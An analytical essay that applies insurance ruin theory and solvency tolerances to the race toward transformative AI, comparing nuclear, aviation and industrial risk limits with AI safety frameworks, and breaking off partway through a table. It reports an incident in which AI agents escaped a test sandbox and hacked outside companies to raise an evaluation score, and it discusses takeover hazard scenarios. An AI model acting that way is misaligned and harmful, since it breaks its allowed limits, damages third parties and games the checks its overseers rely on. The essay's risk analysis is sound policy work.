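# Ruin Probability and Solvency Rules Applied to the Race toward Transformative AI

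## Background: ruin, solvency and the AI race

Ruin theory is the branch of insurance mathematics that studies the chance that an insurer will run out of money. Actuaries use it to work out how much capital an insurer needs and how much it must charge. Regulators consider a similar probability, usually over a single year, when they write solvency rules, which set the capital an insurer must hold to stay in business. Developers of advanced AI, and the governments that back them, are in a comparable position because they collect gains while risking losses, some of which could destroy the company or much more besides. Much of the insurers' reasoning also applies to them, though some of it does not.

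### One insurer and its surplus

An insurer might start with 5 million euros, collect 1.1 million a month in premiums, and pay claims that average 1 million a month over the long run. Actuaries call its starting capital plus premiums received minus claims paid its surplus. If claims exactly match the average for thirteen months, the surplus grows to 6.3 million. If a storm then brings claims of 8 million in the fourteenth month, the surplus falls to minus 0.6 million and the company cannot pay them all. Ruin occurs when the surplus falls below zero.

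The insurer's prices were high enough. If the same storm had come in the sixtieth month, after nearly five years of average claims, the insurer would have paid everyone and had 4 million left. Ruin depends on the order in which gains and losses arrive, so a business that is profitable on average can still be ruined if a large loss comes too early.

The ruin probability is the chance that this happens within a stated period, or ever. If claims have no upper limit, no amount of starting capital can reduce it to zero, so a decision-maker or regulator has to choose a ruin tolerance, which is the highest ruin probability they will accept over a stated period. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, set it at one in 200 over a year.

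Ruin is a technical term for an insurer's surplus falling below zero. A company whose surplus is negative for only a week may recover by borrowing, so some mathematicians use "Parisian ruin", which occurs only if the surplus stays negative for long enough. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) lists several recent papers on it. Outside insurance, the term needs a broader meaning that covers any loss after which the party cannot continue or recover.

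The insurer's problem is tractable because of how claims behave. In the standard model, claims arrive at random times at a steady average rate, and their sizes are drawn independently from one distribution. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011) explain in *Notes on risk theory* that an insurer gathers a large group of policyholders whose individual costs are highly random, and the law of large numbers makes the total fairly predictable. They contrast this insurance risk with uncertainty about the return on the insurer's investments. Claims patterns change slowly, so past losses are a decent guide to future ones. A swing in interest rates affects the whole portfolio at once, so adding policyholders does not smooth it out. An AI catastrophe would be much more like the interest-rate swing, and there are no past cases to learn from.

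Ruin theory began with the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg, whose 1903 doctoral thesis described an insurer's total claims as a random process before mathematicians had a general theory of such processes. He took up the probability of ruin itself in work of 1926, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, though summaries such as *Ruin probability for the quota share model with phase-type distributed claims* (2023) often date the whole model to 1903. Few readers could follow Lundberg's thesis or his later work, but Harald Cramér, another Swede, understood them and turned the ideas into a coherent theory in monographs of 1930 and 1955. The Cramér-Lundberg model, named after both men, is still the starting point for calculating ruin probabilities.

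### Why ruin is different from a large loss

An insurer that loses half its surplus can raise its prices and rebuild, but a ruined insurer collects no more premiums, so it cannot use later good years to make up for the bad one.

A venture's expected value can grow quickly even when the venture will probably be ruined. Suppose that each year a venture has a 95 percent chance of growing by 20 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing everything for good. Its expected value rises by 14 percent a year (0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14), which compounds to about 700 times the starting stake over fifty years. The chance that it survives those fifty years is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent. The high average comes entirely from the few ventures that survive and grow enormously. An investor who can hold a thousand such ventures may be content with that average, but someone who has only one, and whose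 own survival depends on it, has reason to look at the 8 percent.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, built a general argument for caution on this asymmetry. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point from which a process cannot return, like a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep playing. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin looks reasonable once, but the same reasoning justifies taking it again. After ten thousand rounds the chance of ruin is about 63 percent, and after fifty thousand it is above 99 percent. They conclude that policy-makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, and that weighing costs against benefits no longer makes sense for such risks.

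The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk per round does not fall too quickly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks then add up to only 2 percent over all future time, so the chance that catastrophe ever happens is about 2 percent. Similarly, in Lundberg's model, if an insurer's premiums exceed its average claims, its surplus tends to grow and it has a real chance of never being ruined. Whether repeated risk-taking makes ruin certain therefore depends on whether protection grows fast enough relative to exposure, which is an open empirical question for AI. Taleb and colleagues also claim that the harm from ruin is infinite, so no finite gain can offset it. That is a value judgment, and most economists who write about AI risk do not share it.

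### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is easier to work with when the danger is a single catastrophe rather than a stream of claims. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies hazard rates to AI in several papers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and takes its approach from economic models of environmental disaster.

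Turning a hazard rate into a probability takes one step. Cut the period into short intervals. If the hazard rate at time t is λ(t), the chance of getting through an interval of length dt is about 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiply all these survival chances together and the result is e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

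P = 1 − e^(−H)

At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than the 12 percent given by adding the monthly risks, because a catastrophe can occur in a given month only if none has occurred before. The gap widens with time. At the same rate, P is 45 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Hazards from separate sources also add, so if three developers each create a hazard of 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.36 and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent.

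The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a risk stated for a whole period into an average monthly hazard. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example covering the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39, which averages 7.7 percent a month over the 18 months.

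That average may match almost no actual month. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps the 75 percent and assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest. This gives an average hazard rate of about 2 percent a month for the first fifteen months and about 35 percent a month for the final three. All these inputs are judgments made for a scenario. Nobody has measured the hazard of an AI system the way an insurer measures the frequency of house fires.

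### Transformative AI and the race to build it

The term transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any of three tests:

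- It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI need not have a human-like mind or even broad competence. A system that excelled at a few important sciences and was useless at everything else could count, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence". It is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admits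 that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. The milestones of the AI Futures Project are more practical for calculating ruin, since they give the period of danger a beginning and an end. AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would very probably pass Karnofsky's tests. The lower milestones are no longer remote. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

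The race is the competition to reach transformative AI first. Gan's analysis centres on the mismatch that makes it a race in the economic sense among companies. A company that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra hazard it creates, and the rest falls on its rivals and everyone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Fortune (2026)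 that the chief executives would like to disarm but expect that if they did so unilaterally, competitors would take their place and investors would remove them.

Such statements deserve some suspicion, since a company can say "we would stop if the others did" without changing anything it does. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory third-party audits. The agreement that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't settle whether they are sincere. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they go.

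States race too, and for them the prize is power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models states and companies together and assumes that whoever comes second ends up with almost nothing. It also drops the usual assumption in investment theory that a failed project can cost its backer no more than the money invested. If an AI system escapes control, the leader, the follower and the bystanders all suffer the loss.

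### From insurer to AI developer

The insurer's accounts translate into those of a developer, or of a state that promotes one, as follows.

| In insurance | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Premiums | Capability gains: revenue, scientific results, strategic advantage |
| Claims | Losses that AI causes, from a security breach to loss of control |
| Capital | Money, safety knowledge, or the capacity to recover |
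| Ruin | A loss after which the company, the state or humanity cannot continue or recover |
| Ruin tolerance | The highest probability of such a loss that a developer or regulator accepts |

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused some model training and carried on. In insurance terms this was an ordinary claim, a loss that money and engineering time could absorb. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would be a total loss, which no reserve is large enough to cover.

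This is why capital needs three counterparts in the table. Money pays for damage after the fact. The capacity to recover, for instance by shutting a model down and restoring the systems it has damaged, keeps a bad event from becoming a final one. Safety knowledge makes the bad event less likely in the first place. In the model in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard at any given level and pace of capability is multiplied by e^(−S), so each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. This kind of prevention, which an insurer's reserve cannot provide against storms, is the only capital that helps when the possible loss is total.

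The translation fits poorly in two other places. An insurer both collects the premiums and pays the claims, whereas an AI developer keeps much of the gain and leaves most of the losses from a catastrophe to other people. An insurer also knows from experience what claims to expect, whereas nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan therefore treats the productivity of that research as unknown, although the whole value of the stock of knowledge depends on it.

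No regulator applies the insurer's full procedure to AI, and no established doctrine covers how to do so. The parts come from largely separate literatures. Actuaries developed the surplus model, and insurance and banking law provided the practice of turning a risk tolerance into a capital requirement. The race models and the work on how much risk to accept for how much growth come from economics. The proposals to cap the monthly risk of AI companies come from recent policy writing. In introducing the paper on risk ceilings, Gan places it among studies of environmental catastrophe, growth, racing and regulation, without mentioning ruin theory. Tan writes of "systemic ruin" but builds on the theory of investment timing.

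Engineers ran into the same difficulty when they applied ruin theory to wireless communication. *Building Resilience in Wireless Communication Systems With a Secret-Key Budget* (2024) treats a communication system rather like an insurer, with a budget that can run out. The engineers could keep the theory's concepts and definitions, but the systems differed too much from insurance companies for the existing results to apply directly, so they had to adapt them.

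## Deciding what counts as ruin and how much of it to tolerate

An insurer can define ruin from its accounts. For an AI developer, ruin could mean events of very different sizes, and limiting the risk of one may not limit the risk of the others. Anyone who sets a ruin tolerance for AI therefore has to decide whose ruin it covers and what unit to measure the risk in before choosing a number.

### Whose ruin

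The smallest event that counts as ruin is a developer's insolvency. Damages, fines or lost revenue exceed what the company owns, its shareholders lose their money, and competitors hire its staff and buy its data centres. A bigger loss could exceed everything that insurers and the state can pay, as might happen if a cyberattack took down a large country's power grid for months. Many victims would never get full compensation, but the country would survive and could rebuild. Nobody could rebuild after a total loss, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

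*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates risks to a business from risks to society. Investors accept a high chance that a start-up will fail. People outside the company have little reason to object to that, but they would have strong reason to object to the same chance of a disaster that killed them.

A total loss also ends the company, so it counts toward the company's ruin probability, but a developer can meet a limit on that probability without making a total loss less likely. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in capital. Each year it faces a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $30 billion and, separately, a 0.4 percent chance of causing a total loss. Its ruin probability is about 2.4 percent a year, and a regulator tells it to keep that below 0.5 percent. If the company raises another $15 billion, the lawsuit can no longer bankrupt it,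 and its ruin probability drops to 0.4 percent, which meets the limit. The chance of a total loss is still 0.4 percent a year, or 7.7 percent over 20 years.

An ordinary solvency calculation would probably leave out even that 0.4 percent, because it models claims, and nobody would be left to file one after an extinction. If a riskier model sold well, it could also add to the developer's reserves, making the developer more solvent while putting everyone else in more danger.

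AI companies' definitions of harm don't separate these events either. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve of them. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither definition has an upper bound. If xAI set a single maximum probability for harm above its threshold, it would have to cover both a billion-dollar hack and human extinction. A probability high enough to be workable for the hack would be far too high for extinction, so a total loss needs a separate tolerance.

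### The unit

Nobody can say whether 1 in 10,000 per model release is stricter than 0.5 percent a year without knowing how many releases there will be. To compare such tolerances, convert them to one period. If the chance of ruin is p each time and each time is a fresh draw, the chance over n times is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An annual ruin probability of 0.5 percent, the most that EU insurance rules allow, compounds to 9.5 percent over 20 years. A probability of 1 in 10,000 per release compounds to about 0.5 percent over 50 releases. The per-release limit would be much stricter than the annual one if developers together made those 50 releases over ten years, and about equal to it if they made 50 a year.

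| Tolerance | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent a year | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 percent a month, a cap proposed for AI developers | 11.4% | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 per release, 5 releases a year | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 per release, 50 releases a year | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 percent for a ten-year programme | 0.1% | 1% |

The total chance of ruin depends heavily on the assumption that each release is a fresh draw. Suppose instead that all 50 releases rely on the same training method, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would show up at the first release. Surviving that release proves the method sound, so the chance of ruin over all 50 stays at 1 in 10,000. The same tolerance per release can therefore allow a total chance of ruin anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, depending on how closely the releases resemble one another. A regulator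 who doesn't know which case applies would be wise to plan for the higher figure.

Measuring risk per release also misses harm that occurs before a release. The OpenAI agents that escaped a locked test environment in July 2026 did their damage during an evaluation. Measuring risk per unit of activity also lets the total risk grow with the activity. If airlines have one accident per 10 million flight hours, doubling the hours doubles the accidents. Aviation can tolerate this because the industry survives any single crash.

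An annual tolerance avoids that problem, but averaging over a year can hide a short period of high risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found this with reactors, whose risk can be much higher than usual while the plant is in some temporary configurations. Because its existing objectives used annual averages, NRC (1998) raised the possibility of a separate numerical goal for those periods. The hazard is similarly concentrated, on a larger scale, in the scenario that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, where three quarters of it falls in the last three months. Where the hazard can rise that fast, a monthly limit is much more useful than an annual one.

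The remaining option is to set a tolerance for a whole programme, for instance 1 percent for the entire transition to transformative AI. Any risk that developers run in one year then reduces what they may run in the next. This matches what people presumably care about, which is whether humanity gets through the transition without ruin. But it is hard to enforce, because nobody knows when the programme will end, and a regulator who discovers that developers have exceeded the limit can't undo the risk they have already run. A practical rule would probably need both a limit for the whole programme and a monthly limit derived from it.

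The total risk these figures allow also depends on whether they apply to each developer or to all developers together. If ten developers each keep their risk of ruin to 0.5 percent a year, the combined risk can be as high as 4.9 percent a year.

### How other fields chose their numbers

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for decades without saying how much risk they were accepting. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes the history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The law required "adequate protection" without defining it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". Engineers could not yet calculate that probability, so they assumed the worst about certain hypothetical accidents and designed against those. A method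 for estimating the risk of a whole reactor became available only in 1975.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once per million reactor-years. In 1976 the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same figure for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the committee drafted a full set of goals, each with an upper limit, above which regulators would not accept the risk, and a lower target. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If this is an exponent, as is usual in such rules, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each.

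In 1983 the NRC adopted a limit on core melts of 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, for a two-year trial during which its staff could not use it to license plants. A country with 100 reactors that exactly met this limit would have a 33 percent chance of at least one core melt in 40 years. In 1986 the NRC dropped the figure from its final policy. It proposed that staff study a guideline of less than one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years, and it kept two objectives that compare nuclear risk with the risks people already run. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents, and a similar rule applies to cancer. Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the limit under the first rule was about 1 in 2 million a year.

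The advisory committee warned in 1987 that nobody could calculate such risks precisely, even though engineers had been building and running nuclear plants for thirty years. Data varied, engineers understood some of the physics poorly, and every analysis left something out. The committee recommended that the staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were good enough, not to pass or fail particular plants.

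The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a range instead of a single number. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which sorted risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever their benefits, and risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable. The operator must keep reducing any risk between the two limits until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

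HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended this scheme beyond nuclear power. It sets the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Workers, who have some choice and are paid, may face up to 1 in 1,000 a year. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE did not expect every industry to use identical limits. The 1992 document explains that hazards differ between industries and that some are arguably easier to accept than others.

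The most famous figure comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Manufacturers show that they meet this limit by calculating an average probability per flight hour, a measure covered in its own section of the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*.

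The number came from rough estimates. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. Engineers blamed a tenth of them on aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours, and aimed for fewer than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each destroy it, and divided the target by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each condition. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, calls that assumption arbitrary, but it let engineers check one system against the target before they had analysed the whole aircraft. European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

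The 10^-9 limit therefore applies to each way an aircraft can fail, not to the aircraft as a whole. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts it to one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years. For all 100 failure conditions together, the figure would be one per 1,142 plane-years, with both figures assuming continuous flight. An AI regulator who applied 10^-9 to AI catastrophe as a whole would be demanding a hundred times more safety than aviation does. Dividing the total is still worth copying, because a tolerance for AI catastrophe also has to be shared among the ways it could happen and the companies that could cause it. AI regulators can't copy aviation's first step, because it relied on a count of accidents.

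None of these limits concerns the end of humanity. Physicists have considered that possibility twice, first in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. A much-repeated number from that case comes from an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 with Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the American bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

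If this account is accurate, it is a textbook case of setting a ruin tolerance in advance and then applying it, but it may well not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who had done the early calculations, insisted in a 1976 article that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to report. In the technical report they completed in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that a burning atmosphere would gain with the energy it would lose. They found a margin of safety but gave no odds. The figure rests on one journalist's memory of a conversation, fourteen years after the test. Even if Compton did give it, a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive means 6,900 expected deaths.

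The later case arose around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole planet into a different kind of matter. Physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and one group used this to show that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this bound is not reassuring. With 6 billion people at stake, it still allows an expected 120 deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill that many people. Kent calculated that a chance of extinction consistent with the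 rules for radiation hazards would be about 10^-15 a year, even without counting future generations. He also recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

### Tolerances for AI

Koessler and colleagues bring this practice to AI. They define a risk threshold as a direct statement of how much risk is too much, such as a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before the company has to add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded but too hard to check reliably for now. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then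 rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

They found that the tolerated frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year in other industries, so people can cite precedents for very different limits.

Campos and colleagues are more demanding and want every developer to commit to an explicit risk tolerance, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario instead, but must still give a numerical probability. Their example allows a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That compounds to about 65 percent over ten years, so developers have good reason to convert an annual tolerance to a longer period before adopting it.

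They also show what a tolerance would do in practice. A developer has to balance the danger of a model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, and the tolerance, and fixing any two determines the third. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer with a fixed tolerance would mostly have to adjust the capabilities. A real tolerance for total losses is therefore in effect a limit on how capable a model may be.

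Campos and colleagues think regulators should decide how much risk to tolerate through a democratic process, and experts broadly agree that companies should not decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in late 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all the statements. Having governments alone set them scored −0.42, and having panels drawn from companies, governments, academia and civil society set them scored 1.08.

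The same experts supported the British scheme, with one threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22). They were lukewarm about expressing thresholds in numbers (0.62), and nearly a third had no view. The statement that a company should not, under any circumstances, deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. This is a serious problem for the insurer's procedure, which needs a number and a consequence for exceeding it.

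None of the 98 statements proposed a figure. The experts gave nearly equal, moderate support to deriving one from expert opinion, from other industries or from a cost-benefit analysis. They were neutral about inferring one from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit also had doubts about borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, according to the OECD's summary, which has the same title as the earlier paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

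Public opinion surveys have so far been of little help in setting a tolerable level of risk, because they tend to measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, and few measure what probability people would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might consider 4 percent acceptable, or might consider even one in a billion too high.

The companies have not filled the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the large developers' industry body, claims that safety frameworks keep risks "within tolerable levels". But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they checked combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it the company would accept. Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent and hopes that the science of quantifying risks will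 improve. The frameworks are weakest on loss of control, where a tolerance matters most. xAI's framework doesn't state a tolerance for it, and Google DeepMind explicitly declines to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because it considers them exploratory. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", justifying them, and explaining how they affect decisions. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, the arrangement that the surveyed experts liked least.

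### The tolerance that continuing implies

A company that never states how much risk it will tolerate still sets a level through its actions. Campos and colleagues argue that when a developer chooses how much protection its safeguards will provide, it also decides how much risk to leave, and outsiders can't see that decision. The same reasoning applies to the choice to build transformative AI at all.

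In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*). Anthropic and other companies are still developing AI. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is a little more than 1 percent a year.

The limits from other fields can be converted into limits on the yearly chance of total loss in two ways, though HSE and the NRC never meant them for that purpose. The first is to use a limit on individual risk unchanged, because total loss would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The second is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. The loosest industrial limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is 1 in a million a year, which averages a thousandth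 of a death a year. For 8 billion deaths, the same average gives a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

| Basis | Chance of total loss per year |
|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate, at 10 percent over ten years | 1 in 95 |
| HSE's upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC's 0.1 percent rule for prompt deaths | about 1 in 2 million |
| Loosest industrial limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled to 8 billion | about 1 in 8 trillion |
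| Kent's figure, from radiation rules | about 1 in 1,000 trillion |

The methods give tolerances that differ by a factor of up to 100 billion, so they can't determine what the tolerance for AI should be. But 1 in 95 is too high by all of them. It is about a hundred times the most permissive limit in the table, which is the level at which HSE would call a risk to the public unacceptable regardless of the benefits.

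One senior researcher's estimate may be wrong, but it is not an outlier. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question had no time limit, so the answers don't convert neatly into annual risks. A 5 percent risk would be about 0.5 percent a year if spread over ten years, and about 0.05 percent a year if spread over a century, which is still five times HSE's limit.

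People who hold such views and keep working on AI can reasonably reply that Hubinger's figure is for the world, and that the risk wouldn't necessarily disappear if Anthropic stopped. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12 percent with a careful company in the race and 13 percent without it, because less careful rivals would take its customers and staff. An employee who believes this can work there with a clear conscience and still think 12 percent is monstrous. The risk they accept by staying is the difference between the risk with them and the risk without them, which in this case is negative. The employees who signed the petition for an international slowdown seem to reason this way, since they asked for a framework that would bind everyone.

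Companies have written this reasoning into their rules. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the company judge its safeguards against those of its competitors. Anthropic's clause, in a policy it has since replaced, covered the case in which a competitor develops a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

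But every developer can reason this way at once. If each of five companies believes the other four would carry on regardless, each can truthfully put its own contribution near zero while the total stays at 12 percent. Koessler and colleagues warn that taking rivals' risk into account could excuse reckless behaviour. The people estimating what rivals would do also have jobs that depend on the answer, and the influence of conflicts of interest on thresholds was among the points on which Schuett's experts agreed most strongly (1.54).

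So the reply can justify an individual's choice, and perhaps a company's, but it doesn't make the total risk tolerable. Governments that could stop all the developers together, whether alone or as a group, can't use the reply, because for them the alternative to 12 percent is whatever risk would remain if everyone held back. They would need to set a tolerance for the industry's combined hazard.

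## How much risk of ruin the gains could justify

Economists have tried to derive a limit on the risk from AI from its potential gains, whereas other industries took their limits mostly from accident records and the risks of daily life. If AI would make life much better, some risk of losing everything might be worth taking, and economists use models to calculate how much. Published estimates of the acceptable risk range from below 1 percent to 97 percent, depending mostly on whether the gain is wealth or years of life, and on whose lives count.

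### The planner's rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the simplest calculation. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, imagines a planner who decides for everyone whether to adopt an AI. With probability d the AI kills everybody at once, and otherwise it makes everybody richer. Utility is a number for how good life is, with death at zero. The planner adopts the AI if

(1 − d) × utility with AI > utility without AI

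so the highest acceptable risk is

d* = 1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI)

If AI raised utility from 8 to 10, for instance, the planner would accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

Jones scales utility using the value Americans put on their own safety. A typical figure is $10 million for a life, or about $250,000 for each year a 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it, and life today has a utility of 6 units.

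How much risk the gains could justify depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same 0.69 units. If γ is 2, the first doubling adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so the total never exceeds 1.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 (6 + ln c) | Utility, γ = 2 (7 − 1/c) |
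|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7. No growth rate can therefore justify a risk of ruin above 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, or about 14 percent.

Even a limit of 1/7 is too high, because the calculation leaves out any growth in incomes without AI. Jones assumes that ordinary growth would continue at 2 percent a year, and that time preference and mortality together discount the future at 2 percent a year. With that growth included, life without AI averages 6.5 units instead of 6, which closes half the gap to the 7 units with AI. The limit falls to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

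These are the limits Jones calculates for a one-time risk, including some cases in which AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10 percent growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
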